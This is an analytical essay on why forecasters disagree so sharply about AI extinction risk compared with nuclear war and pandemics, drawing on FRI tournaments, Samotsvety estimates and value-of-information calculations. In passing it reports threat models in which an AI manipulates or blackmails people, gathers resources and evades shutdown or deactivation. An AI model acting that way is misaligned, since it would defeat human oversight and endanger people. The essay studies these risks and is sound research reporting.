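The only nuclear attacks in history are the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most XPT forecasters took the base rate for nuclear catastrophe to be zero because those bombings killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. Still others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which also gave a base rate of zero.

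Counting one event in 77 years implies about a 10% chance of another by the end of 2030, and counting two implies 20%. Both groups' medians for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by then were lower, at 4% and 4.5%.

Some forecasters who started from zero used the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its annual rate at about 3/*n*. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the upper end is 3.9% a year, which compounds to a probability of about 95% by 2100. That record is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for the rest of the century.

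Near misses provide more data, but the data are less reliable. A forecaster can list the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and guess how likely each was to end in war. If there were ten and each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one would have led to war was about 10%; if each had a 10% chance, it was about 65%. Nobody can check these guesses, some incidents may still be secret, and people disagree about which ones came close to war. One XPT team observed that members with higher forecasts gave more weight to near misses and to leaders' failings during them.

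A nuclear war would become a catastrophe only if a great many weapons were aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter followed. Some forecasters therefore ruled out terrorists as a cause, because they could not plausibly obtain hundreds of warheads. Extinction is even less likely, since the likely targets are mostly in the northern hemisphere and people live on remote Pacific islands and in the Arctic.

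The dispute over nuclear winter is about models that nobody has been able to test. Their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season, and it is unclear how well soot from volcanoes can stand in for soot from burning cities. Some XPT forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophe, while others doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter. Some also distrusted the research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, though a scientist who found that nuclear winter was likely would have good reason to campaign.

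The XPT had only 13 nuclear experts. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, used interviews and surveys to ask 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the centenary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The study used a threshold of 10 million deaths, as Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* explains. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

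That is a ratio of five. On the most similar XPT question, about nuclear catastrophe by 2050, the medians were 3.4% and 1.83%, a ratio of less than two. The gap was therefore wider with a larger group of experts and a less extreme event. If nuclear forecasts agreed because the subject is well understood, one would expect it to be narrower.

The superforecasters' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely over the same period. Yet the XPT superforecasters' 1.83% for the larger disaster, scaled down to about twenty years, is 1.3%, while the later group gave only 1% for the smaller one. The difference is small, and the two panels were different and were asked at different times. But it suggests that median forecasts of nuclear risk can vary by a factor of two or so without a substantive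 reason.

Older estimates vary more. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, national-security experts gave widely varying chances of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The average was about 29%, and no attack happened. For extinction or something equally final, a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives 1% for nuclear war by 2100, the philosopher Toby Ord gives 0.1% by 2120, and Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong give 0.005% by 2115, a 200-fold range. For pathogens, the earlier estimates Williams lists run from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, a 330-fold range. Differing definitions account for some of this variation.

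### Different causes on one scale

A WHO declaration and AI extinction differ in severity, time horizon and historical record as well as in subject, so we can learn little about AI in particular from forecasters agreeing on one and disagreeing on the other. It would be fairer to compare the same forecasters' answers about equally severe events over the same period.

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Not everyone answered every question. For most causes, the group's estimate is the geometric mean of the individual odds. The last column is the highest answer divided by the lowest.

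| Cause | Estimate | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% | 2.2 |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% | 3 |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% | 2 |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | 40 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | 1.25 |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% | 60 |

(Samotsvety's detailed notes give 25% for war, with a range of 20% to 40%. The five answers listed there do average to 25%, and a sixth answer of 18% would bring the figure down to the 23% in the table.)

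The forecasts for war and pandemics stay near the base rates. Samotsvety counted four pandemics of the required size in the past hundred years, which implies a 33.5% chance of at least one in ten years. Five of the six forecasters gave between 21.6% and 30%, citing better treatments and lessons from COVID-19 as reasons to go below the base rate. For war, two world wars in a century imply about 18% per decade, and a longer series covering 1400 to 2000 implies 21.5%. Four of the five listed forecasts for war are between 20% and 25%.

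The six answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. They don't cluster, and even without the lowest answer, the highest is 20 times the next lowest. For a US civil war, leaving out the lowest answer reduces that ratio from 60 to 6. So even with a threshold of a million deaths and a horizon of ten years, these forecasters disagreed far more about AI than about war or pandemics. The spread in AI estimates therefore can't be explained entirely by how extreme extinction is or how far away 2100 is.

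The lack of a historical record can't fully explain the disagreement about AI either. "Something not on the list" has no record by definition, yet the four people who estimated its risk gave answers within a factor of two of each other. The three who estimated the risk from biological weapons agreed even more closely, with very little history to go on. Three or four answers from one forecasting group are weak evidence, but they show that people can agree about a risk even when there are few or no past cases to count.

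The forecasters' comments suggest how they estimated AI risk instead. One put the chance of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, at 40% within ten years, then estimated a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which comes to 40% overall. Another reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%, a larger ratio than the one between the six forecasters' lowest and highest estimates, 1% and 40%. One forecaster was also unsure whether a war caused by AI belonged in the AI row at all, although Samotsvety's rules put a war fought with AI-designed weapons under both AI and war. Some of the gap between the six estimates may come from forecasters answering different questions.

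## Testing for real uncertainty about AI

Uncertainty alone doesn't make people disagree. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, yet everyone gives heads a 50% chance. People who knew nothing about the future of AI could likewise agree on one estimate while all being unsure of it. Forecasters disagree when they start from different assumptions and have no evidence strong enough to override them.

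Suppose the coin might be bent. One person starts as though she had already seen 3 heads in 10 tosses, and another as though he had seen 7, so they give the next toss a 30% and a 70% chance of heads. After both see 500 heads in 1,000 more tosses, their estimates are 49.8% and 50.2%. WHO emergency declarations are somewhat similar, because they recur and forecasters can count them. Advanced AI will arrive once, if at all, so forecasters have no similar count to learn from. If uncertainty about AI explains the spread in their estimates, it should be possible to identify the assumptions on which they differ, and their estimates should converge when they make the same assumptions.

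### How modest differences multiply

The assumptions needn't differ by much. In this invented example, two forecasters break extinction by AI into the same four steps.

| Step | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| If so, people lose control of it | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| If so, a catastrophe follows | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| If so, nearly everyone dies | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
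| All four | 3.2% | 0.036% | 90 |

They never differ by more than a factor of six on a single step, and either could defend any one of these numbers without sounding strange. But the ratios multiply, so their final answers differ by a factor of almost 100.

The example assumes that the second forecaster gives the lower number at every step. If differences on the four steps were unrelated, some would cancel. Four unrelated differences of about threefold typically produce a combined gap of about ninefold, while four in the same direction produce an 81-fold gap. A 90-fold gap therefore suggests either that one step is much more disputed than the others, or that forecasters who give a low number for one step tend to give low numbers for all of them.

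Nuclear extinction would also take several steps, so estimating its risk involves multiplying probabilities too. But forecasters agree that nuclear weapons exist and roughly what one does to a city. With AI, they also have to guess what a dangerous AI will be like.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, FRI looked for the disputed assumptions through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's case fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should shift their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

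The eleven sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted eleven people likely to say more than 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because FRI picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart forecasters are in general, but the study is useful for what it found about the reasons for the gap.

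Its main question was also broader than the XPT's. It covered any "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. FRI also gave the sceptics background reading on the case for concern and arranged question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

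| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Starting median (range) | Final median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.0000001% to 3%) | 0.12% (0.0001% to 2%) |
| Concerned | 25% (4% to 65%) | 20% (2.4% to 55%) |

The two groups' median forecasts started out 250 times apart and finished 167 times apart. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed their change to governments and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

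At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did, so a failure to listen is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. Some participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them.

### Which steps they disagreed about

The two groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI will arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Dividing one median by another gives a rough version of the four-step table with real numbers.

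| | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1 |
| If so, AI kills over 60% of people | 1.1% | 36% | 33 |
| If so, an existential catastrophe | 12% | 63% | 5 |

Ratios of medians are rough measures, and a civilisation could collapse without that many deaths within five years, so only the general pattern is informative. Most of the disagreement is about what happens between the arrival of powerful AI and a mass killing, and a smaller part is about whether any survivors would recover.

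The sceptics doubted that powerful AI would soon become a dominant force. Self-driving cars had handled most situations long before they could handle all of them, and the sceptics expected AI to leave a similar "long tail" of tasks that still need people. They thought that seizing resources in the physical world would require capable robots, which have progressed more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of the cost or a collective decision.

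People on the concerned side replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could get humans to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, so that systems much better than humans would soon follow systems that roughly matched them. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

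They disagreed even more about what goals an AI would have. The concerned group relied heavily on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach if you have more resources and nobody can switch you off. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore take resources that people need to live, or treat people as a threat. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but thought nobody had shown it was likely. They argued that only a small part of the enormous range of possible goals requires getting rid of humans, that deception and violence have drawbacks for whoever uses them, and that an AI trained on human writing might pick up human values. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that other sceptics would find this high.

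In FRI's survey of long-term outcomes, the concerned group and the sceptics were much closer on the risk that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 than on the risk that an AI would cause it, intentionally or not. For deliberate human use, the medians were 0.5% for the concerned group and 0.03% for the sceptics, a ratio of 17. For an AI causing extinction unintentionally, they were 3% and 0.01%, a ratio of 300. For an AI doing so intentionally, they were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600.

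The sceptics expected AIs to cause visible harm before they caused fatal harm, and thought people would notice and shut them down. They also thought safeguards could be very good without being perfect. The concerned group thought that competition would push companies and governments to take known risks, and that nobody knew how to solve the *alignment* problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

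The sceptics doubted that an AI would kill everyone, because many people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. One of them compared the task to eradicating every cockroach on Earth, which no society has ever attempted. A concerned participant answered that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't care about the rest either, and might kill them by taking the land and energy they depended on.

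One participant on the concerned side noticed that the two groups were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Sceptics listed the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out, and got a small chance of extinction. Many of the concerned listed the events that would all have to happen for humanity to survive, and got a small chance of survival. If survival needs four things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk of extinction is about 34%. If extinction needs four things to go wrong and each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.01%. Both calculations are correct given their lists, and both use a 10% chance for each failure. The results differ because any single failure is fatal in the first calculation, while extinction requires all four in the second.

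### How much one answer is worth

FRI asked the participants to find cruxes, preferably ones that would be resolved by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four, including one that extended to 2070.

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, which measures how far a forecaster should expect the answer to move her forecast. She gives the probability of a possible crux, *C*, and the probability of existential catastrophe, *U*, if *C* happens. Those two numbers and her present forecast for *U* determine the probability of *U* if *C* doesn't happen, because her present forecast must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely *C* is to happen or not.

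In one of the study's examples, Alice gives *U* a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happens her estimate of *U* will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will have to fall to

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

The size of a move from a forecast *p* to a new forecast *q* is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

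using base-10 logarithms. This is zero if she doesn't move. For Alice it comes to 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the same calculation would give 0.217. The question therefore has about 2% of the value of knowing the outcome, although its answer would move her estimate by eight points in one direction or four in the other.

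The concerned group's best short-term crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. It was worth 2.4% of the maximum possible value to the group's median member. The sceptics' best, worth 1.2% to their median member, was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. The best question for each individual was usually worth somewhat more. For at least half of the concerned group it was worth more than 5% of the maximum, and for at least half of the sceptics more than 9%.

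### Closing one point of a gap of 22

A crux can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together, so FRI also calculated how much each question would be expected to narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

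For the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts looked like this.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" from METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would bring them closer, because Yael would relax. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22% chance of "yes", and so an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than they started with. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they measure the narrowing on a logarithmic scale and then apply the percentage to the original gap.)

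The expected narrowing of one point in 22 is small mostly because of arithmetic, so it isn't strong evidence that uncertainty about AI hardly matters. A consistent forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should change it now. If Blake and Yael gave the same chance to a "yes", the expected gap would remain exactly 22.7 points, however important the question was to either of them. The one point comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is. Sceptics also have very little room to move, since someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will end up above 1%.

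A question could close nearly all of the gap between two people's forecasts only if they agreed on what each answer would mean for the risk but disagreed sharply about which answer was likely. In the study's hypothetical example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The participants had no question like that. If they had, it would have been fairly easy to see that they were disagreeing about economic growth.

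### Assuming the same facts

The groups' answers about what they would believe if a given event happened are more informative. The first row of the next table shows their starting positions, and the other rows show their median estimates of the risk if each event happens.

| Assumed event | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 250 |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 24 | 25 |
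| Two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier | 17% | 1.3% | 15.7 | 13 |
| World output grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 26% | 0.5% | 25.5 | 52 |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 |
| US growth averages 4% until 2030 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 250 |

Frightening events would raise the sceptics' estimates at least tenfold, which would greatly narrow the ratio between the two groups' estimates but leave most of the gap in percentage points. A solution to alignment would close nearly all of the percentage-point gap by lowering the concerned group's estimates. The sceptics wouldn't change theirs, and they had less reason to, since they weren't very worried about alignment. Under the question's wording, experts chosen by the concerned group would also decide whether alignment had been solved, so a sceptic might not have trusted their verdict.

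The economic-growth question shows why the ratio doesn't fall further. The groups clearly disagreed about the technology. The concerned group's median chance of such growth was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. But participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of a catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make one more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought an economy growing that fast would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that the dangerous kind had arrived.

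People asked to assume the same event may also picture it differently. A sceptic asked to imagine that an AI has resisted shutdown may think of a minor laboratory incident, while a worried person may think of a system holding out against a government. The answers also changed with the time spent on them. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk after the two AI disasters was 37%, above their starting forecast. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below that forecast.

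### Agreement about the near future

The XPT had already shown that forecasters could share a view of the next few years and disagree about the century. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants who were most and least concerned about AI extinction and found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where experts and superforecasters did differ on near-term AI, the differences could be modest. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. (Agreeing didn't make them right. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially.)

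The worried forecasters' predictions for the next few years mostly didn't stand out. They should have if these forecasters were worried only because they expected faster progress, which is the simplest version of the uncertainty explanation.

The adversarial collaboration found much more disagreement about 2030. The median chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. For a hundredfold gain in AI efficiency within a month, the medians were 15% and 2%. These results don't really conflict with the XPT's, because FRI's researchers wrote the XPT questions, while the participants in the later study spent two months searching for questions that would divide them. Even so, some of the questions they chose didn't divide them. The groups gave 65% and 70% on a question about AI coding, and the sceptics' median was twice the concerned group's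 on one about AI solving new mathematical problems.

For another FRI study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked harder for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction risk. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

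But these questions still weren't very informative. The best one, on whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, was only 6.3% as informative as knowing the outcome in advance. The second best, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030, scored 3.6%. The best question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%. There were only eight forecasters, so the exact figures could easily be off, but the pattern is the same as in the adversarial collaboration. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that experts learn more from questions about alignment, while superforecasters prefer questions about concrete harm.

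Low scores like these don't rule out substantial real uncertainty, because someone who expects to learn little by 2030 may think the important events will happen later.

### A thousand years, and other bad outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) mainly argues that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

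The agreement comes from changing both the outcome and the deadline at once. FRI's figures for separate periods make it possible to change them one at a time.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

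Counting a wider range of outcomes cuts the ratio from 167 to under five, but it increases the gap in percentage points. Extending the deadline closes that gap. The concerned group expects nearly all the risk to come before 2100, with only 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics give 12% to the following century and 20% to the rest of the millennium.

So the groups disagree partly about speed and partly about which bad outcomes are likely. Much of the risk that the sceptics see before 2100 comes from harms that humanity would survive. For example, they gave 4% to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, twice the concerned group's figure. Two people can reach similar totals across many harms while worrying about different ones. And a forecast for the year 3023 mostly reflects how much could happen by then.

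Definitions can also make people with the same picture of the future appear to disagree. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that he shared the concerned group's general outlook but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. He would look much more sceptical than the people he agrees with if the question were about extinction.

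### How much this explains

These two groups are almost equally unsure whether powerful AI will arrive this century, so that doubt explains almost none of the gap between them. Uncertainty about what such systems will do explains more. The starting medians were 2.4 orders of magnitude apart. Assuming that one of the more important events in the table above had happened narrowed the gap by 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. This suggests differing expectations about AI account for roughly a third to a half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the share is usually much smaller, but the big exception is when the assumed event is a solution to alignment.

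This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It relies on the events that moved people most, and on their guesses about how they would react to things that hadn't happened. On the other hand, FRI never asked people to assume several events at once, and four alarming discoveries together might sway someone who would dismiss any one of them.

The remaining disagreement is large. Even if AIs had killed people in two escalating disasters, the concerned group's estimate would be 13 times the sceptics'. The sceptics differed even more among themselves, with final forecasts from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold range, although as a group they thought powerful AI very likely by 2100. In the XPT too, very low answers produced most of the extra spread on AI when measured in orders of magnitude. Different expectations about the technology can easily move a forecaster from 2% to 0.1%, but it is harder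 to see what knowledge about AI would lead someone to choose one in a million over one in ten thousand.

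## Testing for difficulty in putting a number on the risk

Perhaps forecasters have no method for deciding whether the risk from AI is one in a million or one in ten thousand, however much they know about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is very worried about AI, seems to agree. Tim Harford, in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, quotes him as calling a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If Hinton is right, forecasters with similar views may write down very different numbers. But they should have much the same trouble with nuclear war and asteroids, so this can explain why AI is *more* disputed only if the trouble is worse for AI.

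### Where a probability could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that trying to put a number on AI extinction risk is hopeless. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past cases, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or cite her own record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction. They reposted the essay in October 2026, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

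They object to governments using the numbers, though they don't mind researchers collecting them and call the XPT the best exercise of its kind. They think a government that burdens people now, for example by stopping companies from releasing open AI models, owes those people a justification beyond someone's hunch.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. They can look at thousands of accidents involving similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

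Pandemic forecasters have many more past cases to work from than AI forecasters do when the question is about WHO declarations or plagues that kill one person in a hundred. Nuclear forecasters have two bombings and a disputed list of near misses. But neither group has a past case of extinction or anything close to it, so they lose most of their advantage on the questions people usually use to compare the three risks.

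The best example of a model is the one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Nuclear test data and some physics indicate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The only human behavior anyone has to guess is whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

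Nuclear forecasters have about half of such a model. They know roughly how many warheads exist and what one does to a city, and they have untested climate simulations, but they cannot use physics to predict whether a president will order an attack. The attempts for AI are weaker. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much that is. Even if they are right on both counts, this only helps them predict when such an AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

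In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues against extrapolating from small AI disasters to large ones, as is done with asteroids. Titotal says that AI, unlike terrorism, has killed too few people to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe only today's technology. Harford is a bit more hopeful. He describes a project that forecasts AI losses of various sizes, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and suggests that we might learn something about the larger losses from those small enough to observe.

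Forecasters may disagree because they imagine different disasters. Small AI accidents are informative about the risk if extinction would be a much bigger version of them. But there might be few accidents to count before it was too late if extinction would come from a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

Even with a good model, a forecaster still has to guess, because the model might be wrong. Suppose the model gives a risk of one in a billion, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the model's figure and depends almost entirely on the two numbers she guessed.

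That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and now predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because accuracy about elections isn't evidence of accuracy about aliens. They think superforecasters are in the same position on AI extinction. Records also wouldn't help much in choosing between the XPT's two groups, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

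If missing cases and models were the main cause of disagreement, forecasters should agree most about natural hazards, which include asteroids. But in the XPT, individual estimates were more scattered for natural hazards than for nuclear war. The test is imperfect, because the category also includes volcanoes and some participants may not have known the asteroid research. Still, it suggests that estimates spread over four or five orders of magnitude on almost any extinction question, whether or not a good model exists. Estimates for AI spread over 5.7 orders, one or two more than that, and only this excess needs an explanation specific to AI.

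### Whether a poor estimate is better than none

A government that throws out all the estimates still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. It may not need a precise figure. Take an invented safety rule whose costs are as bad as 1,000 deaths, and which would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the rule is worth having if

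0.1 × *p* × 800,000,000 > 1,000,

which means a risk *p* above one in 80,000. The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe, 2.13%, and the experts' 12% are both far above that, so the gap between them wouldn't matter for this decision. It would matter a great deal whether the risk was 2% or one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can say anything useful about the size of that risk.

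They also have at least a rough idea of what a low number would be. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. Their limit for optimism is therefore around 0.015%, which isn't far below some of the estimates they reject.

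Khan's answer also supports them by showing how little a percentage may convey. But words are not obviously better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which people attached numbers to common phrases, and the middle half of their answers for "possible" covered as much as 43 percentage points. Two officials who agree that AI extinction is "possible" may, without knowing it, disagree by more than the two groups in the XPT did.

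The most relevant reply is that extinction by nuclear war has no precedent either. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and say that estimates of that risk are just as bad. That would be consistent, but then the lack of precedent couldn't explain why forecasters disagree more about AI than about nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give several reasons why forecasters might put AI risk too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, giving a high estimate can signal membership in the AI safety community, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and leave them out because they hold that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to prove the case. This is a reasonable principle for making laws, but it isn't evidence that the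 true risk is lower than the estimates.

A US government assessment is an example of putting numbers on some risks and not others. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) explains that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the Department of Homeland Security to arrange an expert assessment of risks that could seriously set back civilisation or end it. The research organisation RAND carried it out, and *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

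RAND estimated likelihoods and consequences only "where feasible", according to the bookseller Menrva Books' (2024) summary. For every hazard, it also described what drives the risk, what is uncertain about it, whether it is likely to change over the next ten years, and what might reduce it. Most of that doesn't require a probability. For instance, RAND could say that catastrophic risk as a whole would probably grow over the decade, though not from supervolcanoes or asteroids.

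The assessment's recommendations make the same distinction. RAND's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a Spanish-language notice of the assessment, lists recommendations that include drawing up plans where the evidence is adequate and adapting strategy where the uncertainty can't be resolved. That is sensible advice for an official, but it doesn't help decide how much money each hazard should get, which is one reason people want probabilities.

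### Checking one in a hundred thousand

Suppose that one forecaster gives a certain kind of event a chance of 1 in 1,000, and another says 1 in 100,000. To find out who is right, you need many separate events of that kind. If the first forecaster is right, the chance that none of *n* events happens is

0.999^*n*,

which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. If the second is right, there is only a 3% chance that even one of the 3,000 happens. So 3,000 questions would usually settle it. At one question a week this would take 58 years, and for a risk that the whole world runs once a year, it would take 3,000 years. To tell 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million you would need about three million questions.

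Very small probabilities are even harder to check in tournaments, which add up scores across many kinds of questions rather than thousands of one kind. Under the *Brier score*, a common way of scoring forecasts, the penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of one millionth, and one who said 1 in 100,000 gets almost none. On an everyday question where the event does happen, saying 70% instead of 60% lowers the penalty by 0.07, about as much as the gap between those two forecasters over 70,000 unlikely events that don't happen.

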